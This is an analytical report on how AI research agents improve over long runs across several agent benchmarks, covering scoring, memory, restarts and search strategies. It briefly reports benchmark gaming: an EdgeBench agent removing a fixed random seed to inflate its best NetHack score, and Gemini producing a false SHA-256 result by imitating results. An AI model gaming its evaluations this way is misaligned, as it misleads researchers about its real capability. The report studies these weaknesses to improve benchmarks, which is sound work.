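solution framing = ⅓ × (average over checkpoints 1–5 + average over checkpoints 6–10 + average over checkpoints 11–20)

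If a run ends before the twentieth checkpoint, the formula uses the run's best score for the remaining checkpoints. It ignores any checkpoints after the twentieth. Three invented runs show the effect, each starting with the baseline program, which scores 0 at the first checkpoint.

| Course of the run | Final score | Solution framing |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 0.6 at checkpoint 2 and stops | 0.6 | 0.56 |
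| Reaches 0.3 at checkpoint 2, 0.5 at checkpoint 6 and 0.8 at checkpoint 11 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Prepares for ten checkpoints without any gain, then reaches 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The agent that prepared for a long time had the best final result but the lowest score for solution framing. That score measures early success, whether it came from careful planning, a remembered textbook solution or a lucky first guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss an agent's hidden reasoning and the quality of ideas it never carries out, but the name "solution framing" still overstates what the formula measures.

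Execution measures whether the agent's changes produce working programs. A checkpoint gets 0 if the program fails to run or gives wrong results where the task checks for them. Otherwise, its score depends on how many times the code failed to build beforehand: 1 after no failures, 0.85 after one, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. The final score averages all checkpoints except the starting program. If one change works at once, another works after two failed builds and a third crashes, the agent gets (1 + 0.70 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.57. A working change loses no credit for making the program slower.

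Feedback control combines two things: whether the agent keeps its best result, and how well it recovers when a change lowers the score. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score during the run. A drop of more than 0.01 from one checkpoint to the next counts as a setback, and the agent gets credit for recovering from it:

recovery = (share of the lost score regained ÷ number of checkpoints needed) × discount for extra trials

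feedback control = ½ × retention + ½ × average recovery

The discount applies when the agent tests several versions between checkpoints, so that it can't hide its trial and error. The discount never falls below 0.5. If there are no setbacks, feedback control equals retention.

Suppose an agent's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, stays there for one more checkpoint, and then returns to 0.6, where the run ends. Its retention is 1. The agent regained all of the lost score but took two checkpoints to do it, so if it made no extra trials, its recovery is 0.5 and its feedback control is 0.75. An agent that went straight to 0.6 and stopped would have a feedback control of 1.

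The formula can penalize planning. If an agent rearranges the data in the attention program to prepare for a later gain, and this temporarily slows the program, the formula deducts marks for the time spent below the earlier score, even if the program ends up much faster than before.

### Two routes to nearly the same score

Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 finished almost level in this study, with average scores of 0.652 and 0.663 and identical solution framing scores of 0.555. But Li and colleagues report that Gemini's runs had already reached 83.7% of their eventual best score in the first round after the baseline, while GPT-5.5's had reached only 45.3%.

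Another measure is the share of the gap between the first-round score and the maximum of 1 that the agent later closed. An agent that scores 0.4 in the first round and 0.7 at best has closed half of the remaining 0.6. On average, GPT-5.5 closed 46.9% of the gap and Gemini closed 16.5%. The table lists this share for all seven models.

| Model | Average final score | Share of best score in first round | Remaining room filled later | Rounds scored per run | Builds per round |
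|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 53.4% | 53.0% | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 46.3% | 50.8% | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 45.3% | 46.9% | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.652 | 83.7% | 16.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.587 | 52.5% | 34.1% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 58.4% | 28.7% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 64.0% | 33.1% | 4.9 | 5.2 |

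The last two columns cast doubt on the idea that Gemini has good first ideas while GPT-5.5 works by trial and error. Gemini averaged only 2.5 scored rounds per run, but it built its program (turned the code into something it could run) about 7.5 times before each one. GPT-5.5 averaged ten scored rounds and built its program about once every two rounds. That comes to roughly 19 builds per run for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5.5.

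Gemini's "first round" therefore often came after several attempts. Agents were instructed to save each change before running the main experiment, but Gemini seems to have saved less often than intended. Some of the contrast between the two models may come from when they save their work. Counting builds is an imperfect way to count trials, since an agent can build a program without timing it and many Python tasks need no build. But the two models spent about the same time on each task, 66 minutes for Gemini and 70 for GPT-5.5, which also suggests that Gemini did more work per round.

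The same problem affects their other scores. Gemini scored higher on feedback control, 0.920 to 0.858, although GPT-5.5 recovered from setbacks much better, averaging 0.61 to Gemini's 0.32. Gemini ran so few rounds that its results had little chance to get worse, and a run without setbacks gets full marks if it keeps its best result. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback control score, 0.928, for much the same reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading the measure on its own. Execution scores vary less, from 0.880 for Kimi to 0.967 for Opus, with GPT-5.5 at 0.958 and Gemini at 0.889.

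Agents also struggle with different things depending on the kind of task. On the CUDA tasks, solution framing averaged only 0.370 and execution 0.850, so agents had trouble both finding a fast approach and making it work. In model development, almost every change ran (execution was 0.985), but feedback control was 0.743, the lowest of any category. Agents could easily start another training job but had more trouble turning the results into lasting progress.

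The results from the seven models offer some support for the view that persistence matters. Average final score has a correlation of about 0.63 with the number of scored rounds, but only about 0.1 with estimated first-round score. The estimate is rough and multiplies each model's average best score by its first-round share. With seven models, a correlation of 0.63 can easily arise by chance, and the hidden trials make the first-round figures unreliable. Opus 4.7, the strongest model, gained heavily in both phases, reaching just over half of its best score in the first round and then making about half of the remaining possible improvement.

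Agents also seem to learn about a task through repeated trial. When Li and colleagues erased an agent's memory halfway through a run, its next version was usually worse. Lessons from earlier tasks seem to help mainly at the start. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents that kept information from earlier tasks with the same agents starting afresh. All five made faster progress with the stored information, mostly because they reached a working solution sooner, and for some because that solution was better. Once the researchers subtracted the score of the first working solution, no agent kept an advantage, so the stored information had no clear effect on the search that followed.

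### How original are the solutions?

Repeated trial could lead to a new idea or just to a careful combination of old ones. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the 252 best solutions into eight categories, using the code changes, the history of saved versions and the agent's journal. Combinations of several established techniques formed the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), and were far more common than new ideas. For example, one agent sped up a search engine with a standard index and then added about ten well-known refinements over more than 20 rounds.

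A solution counted as novel only if its central idea lay clearly outside the usual methods for the task. A textbook technique didn't qualify, however well applied, and neither did a large collection of them. Opus 4.8 had instructions to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. Only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel after the researchers' own check.

GLM-5.2 produced one of the three solutions, a sorting circuit built from reversible operations that compares numbers without the usual extra wires for intermediate results. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving, shifting it accordingly and correcting the remaining error. LongCat-2.0 had to disable an image classifier by changing as few bits as possible, and found a few bits to change in a layer that rescales the signals passing through the network. Li and colleagues describe these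 solutions as using familiar components in an unexpected way. None came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, though three cases are far too few to compare models.

The true number could be higher. The researchers checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 called novel, so they would have missed any that it wrongly called ordinary. They also looked only at the highest-scoring of the three runs, which leaves out any original approach that scored lower than a standard one. AutoLab also gives agents little reason to be original. Experts have spent decades on problems like sorting and Fourier transforms, and an agent with a few hours will usually gain more by applying what they found.

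## Does one long run achieve more than many short ones?

An agent's best score so far can't fall, so it tends to rise over a long run even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose each independent attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in six attempts is then 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A chart of the best result would usually show progress, even though the sixth attempt was no more likely to succeed than the first.

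ByteDance's researchers ran into this problem while building *EdgeBench*. In one task, the agent writes a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game with a large element of chance. One agent removed a fixed random seed because more variable results would give it better odds of a high score. Across its 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks where they found such weaknesses.

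### One continued run against six fresh starts

A fair test gives the short attempts the same total time as the long run. ByteDance's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 both ways on 17 tasks. In the long runs, it worked for 12 hours and kept its files, its results and all its feedback. In the short runs, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best one counted. The long runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best short attempts averaged 36.1.

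Continuing therefore raised scores more than starting over. The two conditions are equivalent for the first two hours, so the 6.9-point gap opened in the last ten. Across all 134 EdgeBench tasks, Opus gained 12.3 points in those ten hours. If it gained about as much on the 17 tasks, slightly more than half of that gain depended on carrying work forward, and fresh attempts would have produced the rest. This estimate is rough. The 17 tasks seem to be harder than average, so the true share could be quite different.

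The experiment doesn't show whether the continued run did better because the agent kept what it had learned or because it kept its half-finished program. Some of the software tasks require thousands of lines of changes, which an agent that starts again has to rewrite. Two hours may also be a poor length for the short attempts. Two six-hour attempts might have beaten six two-hour ones, and perhaps even the single long run. The experiment tested only one model on 17 tasks, so the size of the gap may differ for other agents.

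People and agents may also choose a different strategy if they expect to work for a week instead of a day, as METR (2026) points out in a post on measuring agents' ability. The first two hours of a 12-hour run are therefore not quite the same as a two-hour run. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

In the gravitational-wave task, the agent benefited from keeping what it had learned earlier in the run. GPT-5.5 raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. After a long series of general edits stopped helping, the judge's feedback showed that the largest remaining error was in the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent then focused on calibrating their masses and raised that part of the score from 64.2 to 89.0 within about an hour. This added about 7 points to the total, since that part counts for 30% of it. In the final hours, the agent left the calibration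 alone and repaired one of the signal curves. An agent that restarted every two hours would have had to find the main error again each time.

Some tasks are too long for short attempts, and making more attempts doesn't help if none of them has a chance of success. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

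Separate attempts also need someone or something to pick the best one. In EdgeBench, the hidden judge does this. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) presents General AgentBench, a test of open-ended requests from several fields, and compares longer runs with parallel attempts. More attempts raised the best result, but the agents often failed to identify it when they had to choose themselves. In longer runs, the growing history eventually made the agents unstable. A curve of the best score so far would not show such a decline, because it stays level when the agent's later work gets worse.

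### A smooth growth curve

ByteDance's researchers ran five models three times on each EdgeBench task. After two hours, all five had reached between 70% and 76% of their 12-hour scores.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
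| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The models differed most on formal mathematics, where Opus averaged 55.0 and DeepSeek 14.1. GPT-5.4 had more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, which may have lowered its later scores.

The researchers found that these averages closely follow a curve with three adjustable numbers:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

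Here S(t) is the average best score after t hours, and Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The midpoint, tmid, is when the score reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score rises. Reaching three quarters of the ceiling takes nine times as long as reaching one quarter when β is 1, but only three times as long when β is 2. The researchers call the curve a log-sigmoid because it looks like a stretched S when each doubling of time takes up the same width on the chart.

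A ceiling of 54.3, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 reproduce Opus's published averages well. (These values come from the averages themselves, not from the researchers' own fit.)

| Hours | Opus 4.8's average | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | not in this test | 52.8 |

If the curve continued to hold, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

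ByteDance's researchers offer a theory to explain the shape. They treat a task as a network of small parts, each worth some of the score. Solved parts help the agent solve neighbouring ones. For example, a working program lets the agent look for bugs, and a proven lemma can shorten a later proof. Progress is slow at first because the agent has few solved parts to build on, and slow at the end because few unsolved parts remain. The rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the task solved, so it is highest when half the task is done.

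On an ordinary clock, this would give the familiar S-curve of a spreading epidemic. To get the log-sigmoid, the researchers assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching, so that progress depends on the logarithm of time:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

The theory depends heavily on this assumption, which implies that an agent with the same parts solved progresses half as fast at hour 10 as at hour 5. The theory also requires that solved parts help with unsolved ones fairly evenly across the network, and that different tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. The researchers acknowledge that the curve can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck or when midpoints are widely spread.

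### Is it a law?

The fit is very close, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model (1 would be perfect). But part of this closeness comes from how the researchers built the data. Best scores never fall, and averaging 134 of them smooths out the jumps. Curves for single tasks include long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, and the error of the fit shrinks steadily as the average includes more tasks. Almost any flexible curve that rises and then levels off should fit such data well.

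Three other S-curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.398 for the log-probit, 0.402 for the log-Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. A straight line against the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717, though it has only two adjustable numbers. The data therefore support a curve that levels off, but they barely distinguish between the four S-curves. The researchers accept that the pattern isn't tied to one formula and prefer the log-sigmoid because of the proposed mechanism.

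Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the agents were learning, because luck alone can produce the same curve. If an agent learns nothing, it might have a constant chance per hour of solving each task. If these chances vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution, with many hard tasks and a few easy ones, the share of tasks solved after t hours is t / (t + tmid), which is the log-sigmoid with β equal to 1. Opus's averages suggest a β close to that. The evidence that Opus used its experience comes from the restart experiment, and the shape of the curve adds little to it.

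The curve may still be useful for forecasting. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the averages up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point. This test isn't very demanding, since the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. The fit also held for four models in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and for two models in 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. These longer runs are better evidence that averages keep rising slowly than that this particular formula is correct.

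ByteDance's researchers also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They picked 18 tasks on which different models had similar first scores, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. This gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best score.

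Recent models clearly improve faster on these tasks, but the gain may not all be learning. Of two models with equally low first scores, one may know more about the subject and so fix its first version much faster. Without fresh starts as a comparison, the measure also can't separate better use of feedback from better odds on each new try. The doubling can't continue indefinitely on this scale, since a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

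### Keeping the program and erasing the memory

EdgeBench's restarts remove both the unfinished solution and the agent's memory of producing it. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing only the memory. They stopped runs on AutoLab tasks near the midpoint and continued each one in two ways. One agent carried on normally. The other received the same solution but no history, because the researchers had restarted Claude Code, deleted the agent's notes and removed all comments from the code. They then compared the next saved version from each.

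Across 32 tasks, memory raised the average score of the next version for six of the seven models. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, 0.145 on AutoLab's scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 0.036. Memory helped Kimi-K2.7-Code on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, but its average fell by 0.013 because a few unfinished versions scored zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that Opus relies less on its history because it can find a strong solution without that history. Opus may also have had less room to improve by the middle of a run, since its scores were already higher.

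The comparison stops after a single version because an agent without memory could soon relearn what it had lost. An agent that needs one extra round to reread the code and repeat a failed experiment would do worse in this test but might finish with the same score. The results therefore show that memory helps with the next step, but not how much it changes the final result.

Individual cases show what the agents had remembered. GPT-5.5 had discovered that a multi-pass method of sorting numbers scored poorly, but it went back to that method after losing its memory. On the attention task, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached the same general plan with and without its memory, but it could quickly put the finely tuned code in place only with memory. LongCat reused training settings it had found through many trials, while its restarted copy searched again and settled on worse ones.

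Agents with memory also held on to earlier mistakes. In a cryptography task on a graphics processor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a stronger algorithm once, measured it as slow and dropped it. The agent that remembered this kept using a weaker method, and was overtaken by the agent without memory, which tried the stronger algorithm again and implemented it correctly. GLM-5.2 similarly kept refining one way of disabling an image classifier, while its restarted copy tried a bolder variant and got a clearly better result. A fresh start is useful when an agent has abandoned a good idea because its early implementation was bad.

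### Lessons for other tasks

For the lesson experiment that produced Gemini's false result on SHA-256, Li and colleagues chose one source task in each of AutoLab's four categories. Each model took the lessons from its best run on the source task to other tasks in the same category, 19 in all. The researchers compared its three new attempts at each task with its three earlier attempts without lessons.

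| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Kimi improved on average but not in its best runs. If scores vary between runs as much as they did in Xu and colleagues' data, chance would often change an average here by about 0.03. DeepSeek's gain is much larger than that and GPT-5.5's probably is too, but the losses of Gemini and LongCat could easily be due to chance.

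DeepSeek's largest published success also depends on very little data. Its lessons came from the task of selecting training examples and included checking how noisy a measurement is before acting on it. On a task about serving a language model to many users, they raised its average score by 0.26 and its best score by 0.66. There were three attempts, so most of the improvement came from a single run.

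A lesson can mislead an agent that overlooks how a new task differs. Opus 4.7 had learned to store earlier answers for reuse, and it spent six rounds trying this on a program that measures how much two pieces of text differ. Most of the inputs appeared only once, so storing the answers just added work. Gemini's lesson about imitating results was worse because following it raised the score.

The form of the experience also seemed to matter. Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM gained 0.035 on average from their own written lessons, but lost 0.007 when they could instead search all the files from the earlier run. GLM and LongCat each did worse with the other's lessons than with their own. Li and colleagues conclude that models reuse their own lessons best, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only two models and small differences.

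These results suggest trying a series of short runs in which the agent starts each run with notes from earlier ones, an option that EdgeBench's restart experiment leaves out. The agent could then avoid known failures without inheriting a poor design. Bespoke Labs' one-sentence hints recovered much of the benefit of a 24-hour run, which suggests that the notes could be short. But notes, like memory, can carry over a premature conclusion, so the agent would need to record how well it had tested an idea before dropping it.

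### What people and agents gain from larger budgets

An agent can keep improving for 12 hours and still use the time less well than a person would. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) compares agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as little time as possible. It measures human and agent effort in dollars, because an agent's experiments can cost far more than its tokens.

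METR first estimated what it costs people to reduce training time. Answers from two frequent contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction, and a language model's assessment of past contributions gave a similar figure. At $150 an hour, a 1% reduction costs about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then started six agent runs from a March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and plotted each agent's improvement against its spending. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent's improvement equals what people would have achieved for the same money. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more than people would.

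After spending more than $10,000, the agents had horizons between $0 and $3,000. At METR's price for human work, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. The agents' own best recorded times showed more progress, but much of it was luck in the timing measurements. The final programs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting program when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them.

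Ten runs of an agent may not achieve ten times the gains of one run, even if the agent beats people on the first $1,000. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but has none left to pick on a second run. People are slower but can reach higher. This would also limit the value of fresh starts in EdgeBench, because the same model probably finds many of the same improvements in each of its six attempts.

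The estimate of human costs is rough. Frequent contributors may be unusually efficient, and if a 1% gain really costs people $5,000, the agents would stay ahead for longer. METR's scaffold was also wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR argues from the shape of the curves that cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. Even the longest horizon is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human effort that the news site The Decoder cites for the contest. The Decoder also notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do considerably better.

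METR reports the same pattern in RE-Bench and PaperBench, where agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR believes this still describes most tasks, but expects that to change eventually. If agents beat people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

AISI's results with larger budgets are more favourable to agents. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. These results don't contradict METR's, because AISI didn't give people larger budgets for comparison. The tasks also differ. AISI's set includes many separate problems of different lengths, and a larger budget lets agents solve longer ones,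 whereas the speedrun is a single program that people had already spent more than a year improving.

A larger budget also helps more when the agent can check its work. AISI found large gains in programming and cybersecurity, where an agent can run its code or test an attack. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

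## Does wider exploration lead to better results?

An agent with a working program can use its next experiment to refine that program or to try something different. The language model generates the changes, but the scaffold often sets the search method, which is the rules for choosing which version to change next and which results to keep.

### How the main methods choose the next experiment

Suppose an image classifier labels 80% of its validation images correctly. Switching to a larger network lowers this to 78%, because the larger network memorises the training images. Randomly distorting the training images makes memorising harder, but with the original network it lowers the score to 79%. Making both changes together raises the score to 86%.

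Greedy search makes one change, tests it and keeps it only if the score rises. Here it tries and undoes the larger network, does the same with the distortions, and then makes small adjustments to a program stuck near 80%. It gets past that score only if the model happens to propose both changes at once. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, works this way. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares Autoresearch with five agents that search more widely.

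The first version of The AI Scientist lists its ideas at the start and explores them in parallel, giving each one a short series of experiments. If "use a larger network" is on the list, a later experiment in that idea's series can add the distortions and reach 86%. But the agent doesn't use what it learns from testing one idea when it tests the others.

Tree search keeps every version and records which one it came from, so the agent can backtrack. The AI Scientist-v2 always continues from the best-scoring version in the current stage of its work. In the example, that rule fails too, because the larger network stays in the tree at 78% but the agent keeps going back to the version at 80%. The agent's journal of earlier experiments may help, since it could lead the model to combine the two failed changes. AIDE, another tree-search agent, also improves its best working version, but it sometimes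 repairs a randomly chosen broken one instead.

A third tree-search agent, AIRA, uses a rule known as UCT, which gives neglected branches a bonus. In its usual form, the rule is:

priority = average score of the branch + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of tests across all the competing branches, n is the number in this branch, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the agent has tested 18 variants of the small network, averaging 0.80, and two of the larger one, averaging 0.78. With c at 0.1, the small network's priority is 0.84 and the larger one's is 0.90, so the agent returns to the larger network despite its lower average.

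Evolutionary search keeps a varied population of programs. OpenEvolve sorts its programs into a grid by code length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs, and keeps the best one in each cell. A low-scoring program therefore survives if no better one shares its cell. To pick a program to modify, OpenEvolve draws from an archive of the best ones 70% of the time, picks at random 20% of the time, and favours higher scores in the remaining 10%. It does this in several separate populations, which occasionally exchange their best programs.

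Most of the wider methods use some of their experiments on versions that currently look worse. If the larger network had been a bad idea, those experiments would have gained nothing.

### MLE-bench, and why a high score says little about search

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025), which introduced AIRA, used MLE-bench, a 2024 collection of 75 Kaggle contests. It separated the search policy, which picks the version to work on, from the operations that draft and repair code. An agent may return to the right version but fail to write the next change correctly, and a final score doesn't distinguish this failure from a poor choice of version.

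In *ScienceFlow* (2026), Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab reports that its own agent, given 24 hours per contest, would have won a medal in 70.2% of the MLE-bench contests. That is 4.9 percentage points above the best earlier result the paper cites.

The ScienceFlow agent can backtrack further than most. It saves its whole workspace, including trained models and data files, whenever it gets a result. When the model replies without taking an action or its context is nearly full, the agent chooses whether to continue from the current workspace or an older one, and whether to extend the same approach or change direction. A lack of progress doesn't directly trigger this choice. ScienceFlow also has a structured memory, can run several workers in parallel, and uses a controller to stop unpromising jobs, so the overall score can't show how much of the result came from backtracking.

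### Six search methods with the same model

Zou and colleagues designed FML-bench to isolate the effect of the search method. All six agents use GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Each agent gets 100 steps, or runs of the validation test, and each step may take up to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents see only validation scores. At the end, the system tests the version with the best validation score once on hidden data.

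The 18 tasks come from ten areas of machine-learning research, and each starts from a published method in a public code repository. In one, the agent must improve a classifier for handwritten digits whose colours are misleading. In another, it must make a language model forget certain facts without damaging the rest of its knowledge. The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the distance between the best and worst possible results. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% therefore scores 0.10. (Three tasks have no worst possible result, so there the score is the share of the baseline's error that the agent removed.)

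The study has 324 runs, with three runs per task. The last column below gives the averages without one task, in which the agent must stop an attacker from working out which images a classifier was trained on.

| Agent | Search method | Average improvement, 18 tasks | Without the privacy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search, best version first | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.169 |
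| AIDE | Tree search with repairs | 0.178 | 0.157 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Parallel independent ideas | 0.132 | 0.140 |
| AIRA | Tree search with UCT | 0.132 | 0.139 |

Autoresearch, the simplest method, performed almost exactly as well as The AI Scientist v2, the most elaborate, which uses a four-stage tree search with a journal. These were the top two methods, and they also won about equally often in pairwise comparisons across tasks, 57.4% of the time for Autoresearch and 58.5% for The AI Scientist v2. AIRA, whose search rule has the strongest theoretical basis, came last.

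Zou and colleagues describe the two leaders as well above the other four, but this gap depends on very few tasks. On the privacy task, Autoresearch, AIDE and The AI Scientist v2 scored between 0.48 and 0.58, while the other three scored 0.03 or less. Removing that task puts OpenEvolve close behind Autoresearch. Also removing a task on learning new classes in sequence leaves all six averages between 0.143 and 0.165, with Autoresearch fourth. The study is therefore good evidence that a more complex search doesn't guarantee a better result, but it only weakly supports any particular ranking.

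Zou and colleagues also removed some of what the agents normally use: literature search, each agent's own code editor and the averaging of repeated trainings. This makes the comparison fairer but may hurt some agents more than others. GPT-5.4 also isn't among the newest models. When they ran Autoresearch with other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best final results, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best results sooner.

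### What twelve process measures add

FML-bench also uses twelve measures to describe the course of each run, and four of them describe exploration. A separate model, GraphCodeBERT, converts every version of the code into a long list of numbers, which serve as coordinates that place programs with a similar structure close together. Among these four measures, spread is the average distance of the versions from their centre, reach is the greatest distance from the baseline, and uniqueness is the number of clusters divided by the number of valid steps.

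Effective dimension describes whether the versions lie along a few directions or scatter in many:

effective dimension = (sum of the variances)² ÷ sum of the squared variances

Each variance measures how far the versions spread along one direction. Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give an effective dimension of 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 1.22, because most of the spread is along one direction.

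The table compares the two leading agents. Its last column gives each measure's rank correlation with final improvement across all 324 runs (slightly fewer for measures that require some progress). An asterisk marks the correlations that Zou and colleagues count as statistically significant.

| Measure | Autoresearch | The AI Scientist v2 | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 23.4 | 28.4 | +0.09 |
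| Reach | 110.6 | 139.6 | +0.12* |
| Uniqueness | 0.034 | 0.047 | +0.01 |
| Effective dimension | 1.71 | 1.45 | −0.14* |
| Gap between validation and test | 0.033 | 0.025 | +0.10 |
| Share of steps with a valid result | 82% | 73% | +0.09 |
| Average best score over the run | 0.176 | 0.158 | +0.78* |
| Step of first improvement | 9.2 | 16.5 | −0.29* |
| Step of best result | 91 | 74 | +0.10 |
| Share of gain in second half | 19% | 30% | −0.04 |
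| Tokens (millions) | 1.74 | 1.43 | −0.01 |
| Hours | 29.4 | 32.5 | −0.09 |

Autoresearch searched greedily, but its many small accepted changes took it more than twice as far from the baseline as OpenEvolve, which had the lowest reach and the highest uniqueness. "Wide exploration" can therefore mean moving far from the baseline or trying many kinds of program, and an agent may do one without the other.

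Zou and colleagues conclude that early progress and focused exploration are associated with better results, while diversity and cost are not. The early-progress finding is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because the average best score over a run includes the final score. The evidence for focused exploration is very weak. Correlations of 0.12 and −0.14 explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in rank, and with twelve measures, one or two weak results could easily occur by chance. The correlations also combine different tasks. When Zou and colleagues split the tasks into two groups of nine, neither reach nor effective dimension had a significant correlation in either group.

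### Easy gains and hard gains

The split tests an explanation for the tie between the two leaders. Greedy search should do well on tasks where many small changes help, and wider search on tasks where most changes fail and only a different approach improves the result further. To sort the tasks, Zou and colleagues calculate an opportunity density, roughly how much the agents improved relative to how far they moved from the baseline.

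On the nine dense tasks, Autoresearch averaged 0.349, ahead of the other five agents. On the nine sparse tasks, it averaged only 0.035, about half of The AI Scientist v2's 0.067. Early progress also mattered less on the sparse tasks, where the step of the first improvement did not correlate with the final result, and runs that made more of their gains in the second half tended to do better.

The explanation is plausible, but this isn't an independent test of it, because the researchers calculated the densities from the same runs. A task therefore counts as dense partly because agents such as Autoresearch did well on it. The difference on the sparse tasks also comes almost entirely from two of them, the coloured digits and a task on learning from unlabelled images. On the other seven, the two agents' averages are almost equal.

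Zou and colleagues then built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, around the idea. It begins by searching greedily. If its best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it starts up to three branches from its best versions and works on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, so a new learning rate doesn't count. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 across all tasks, ranking second on the dense tasks with 0.345 and first on the sparse ones with 0.071.

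AdaptiveSearch leads The AI Scientist v2 by only 0.015 overall. Given the variation between runs that Zou and colleagues report, chance alone would typically separate the two leading agents' averages by about 0.017, so AdaptiveSearch may be no better. It also had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a new problem, because it judged whether a branch had moved far enough using the greatest distance any agent had reached on the same task in the 324 earlier runs.

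The result also doesn't show that noticing a lack of progress is what helped. AdaptiveSearch starts with the same method as Autoresearch, which averaged an improvement of less than 0.025 over its whole run on three of the nine sparse tasks. On those tasks, the rule would probably have applied as soon as it could, halfway through. An agent that always opened new branches halfway through might have done just as well, but Zou and colleagues didn't test one.

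### Why the first version of FML-bench favoured broad exploration

In October 2025, Zou and colleagues published a first version of FML-bench with the opposite conclusion. It tested three agents on eight tasks: the first AI Scientist, AIDE, and Claude Code instructed to refine one line of work. The AI Scientist searched most broadly and, when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the best result on four of the eight tasks. The same agent is tied for last place in the 2026 version.

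The earlier study also found a positive correlation between exploration diversity and performance on five tasks, though it used a loose threshold of p < 0.15. The 2026 version uses the same formula to measure spread, but its correlation with performance there is +0.09 and not significant.

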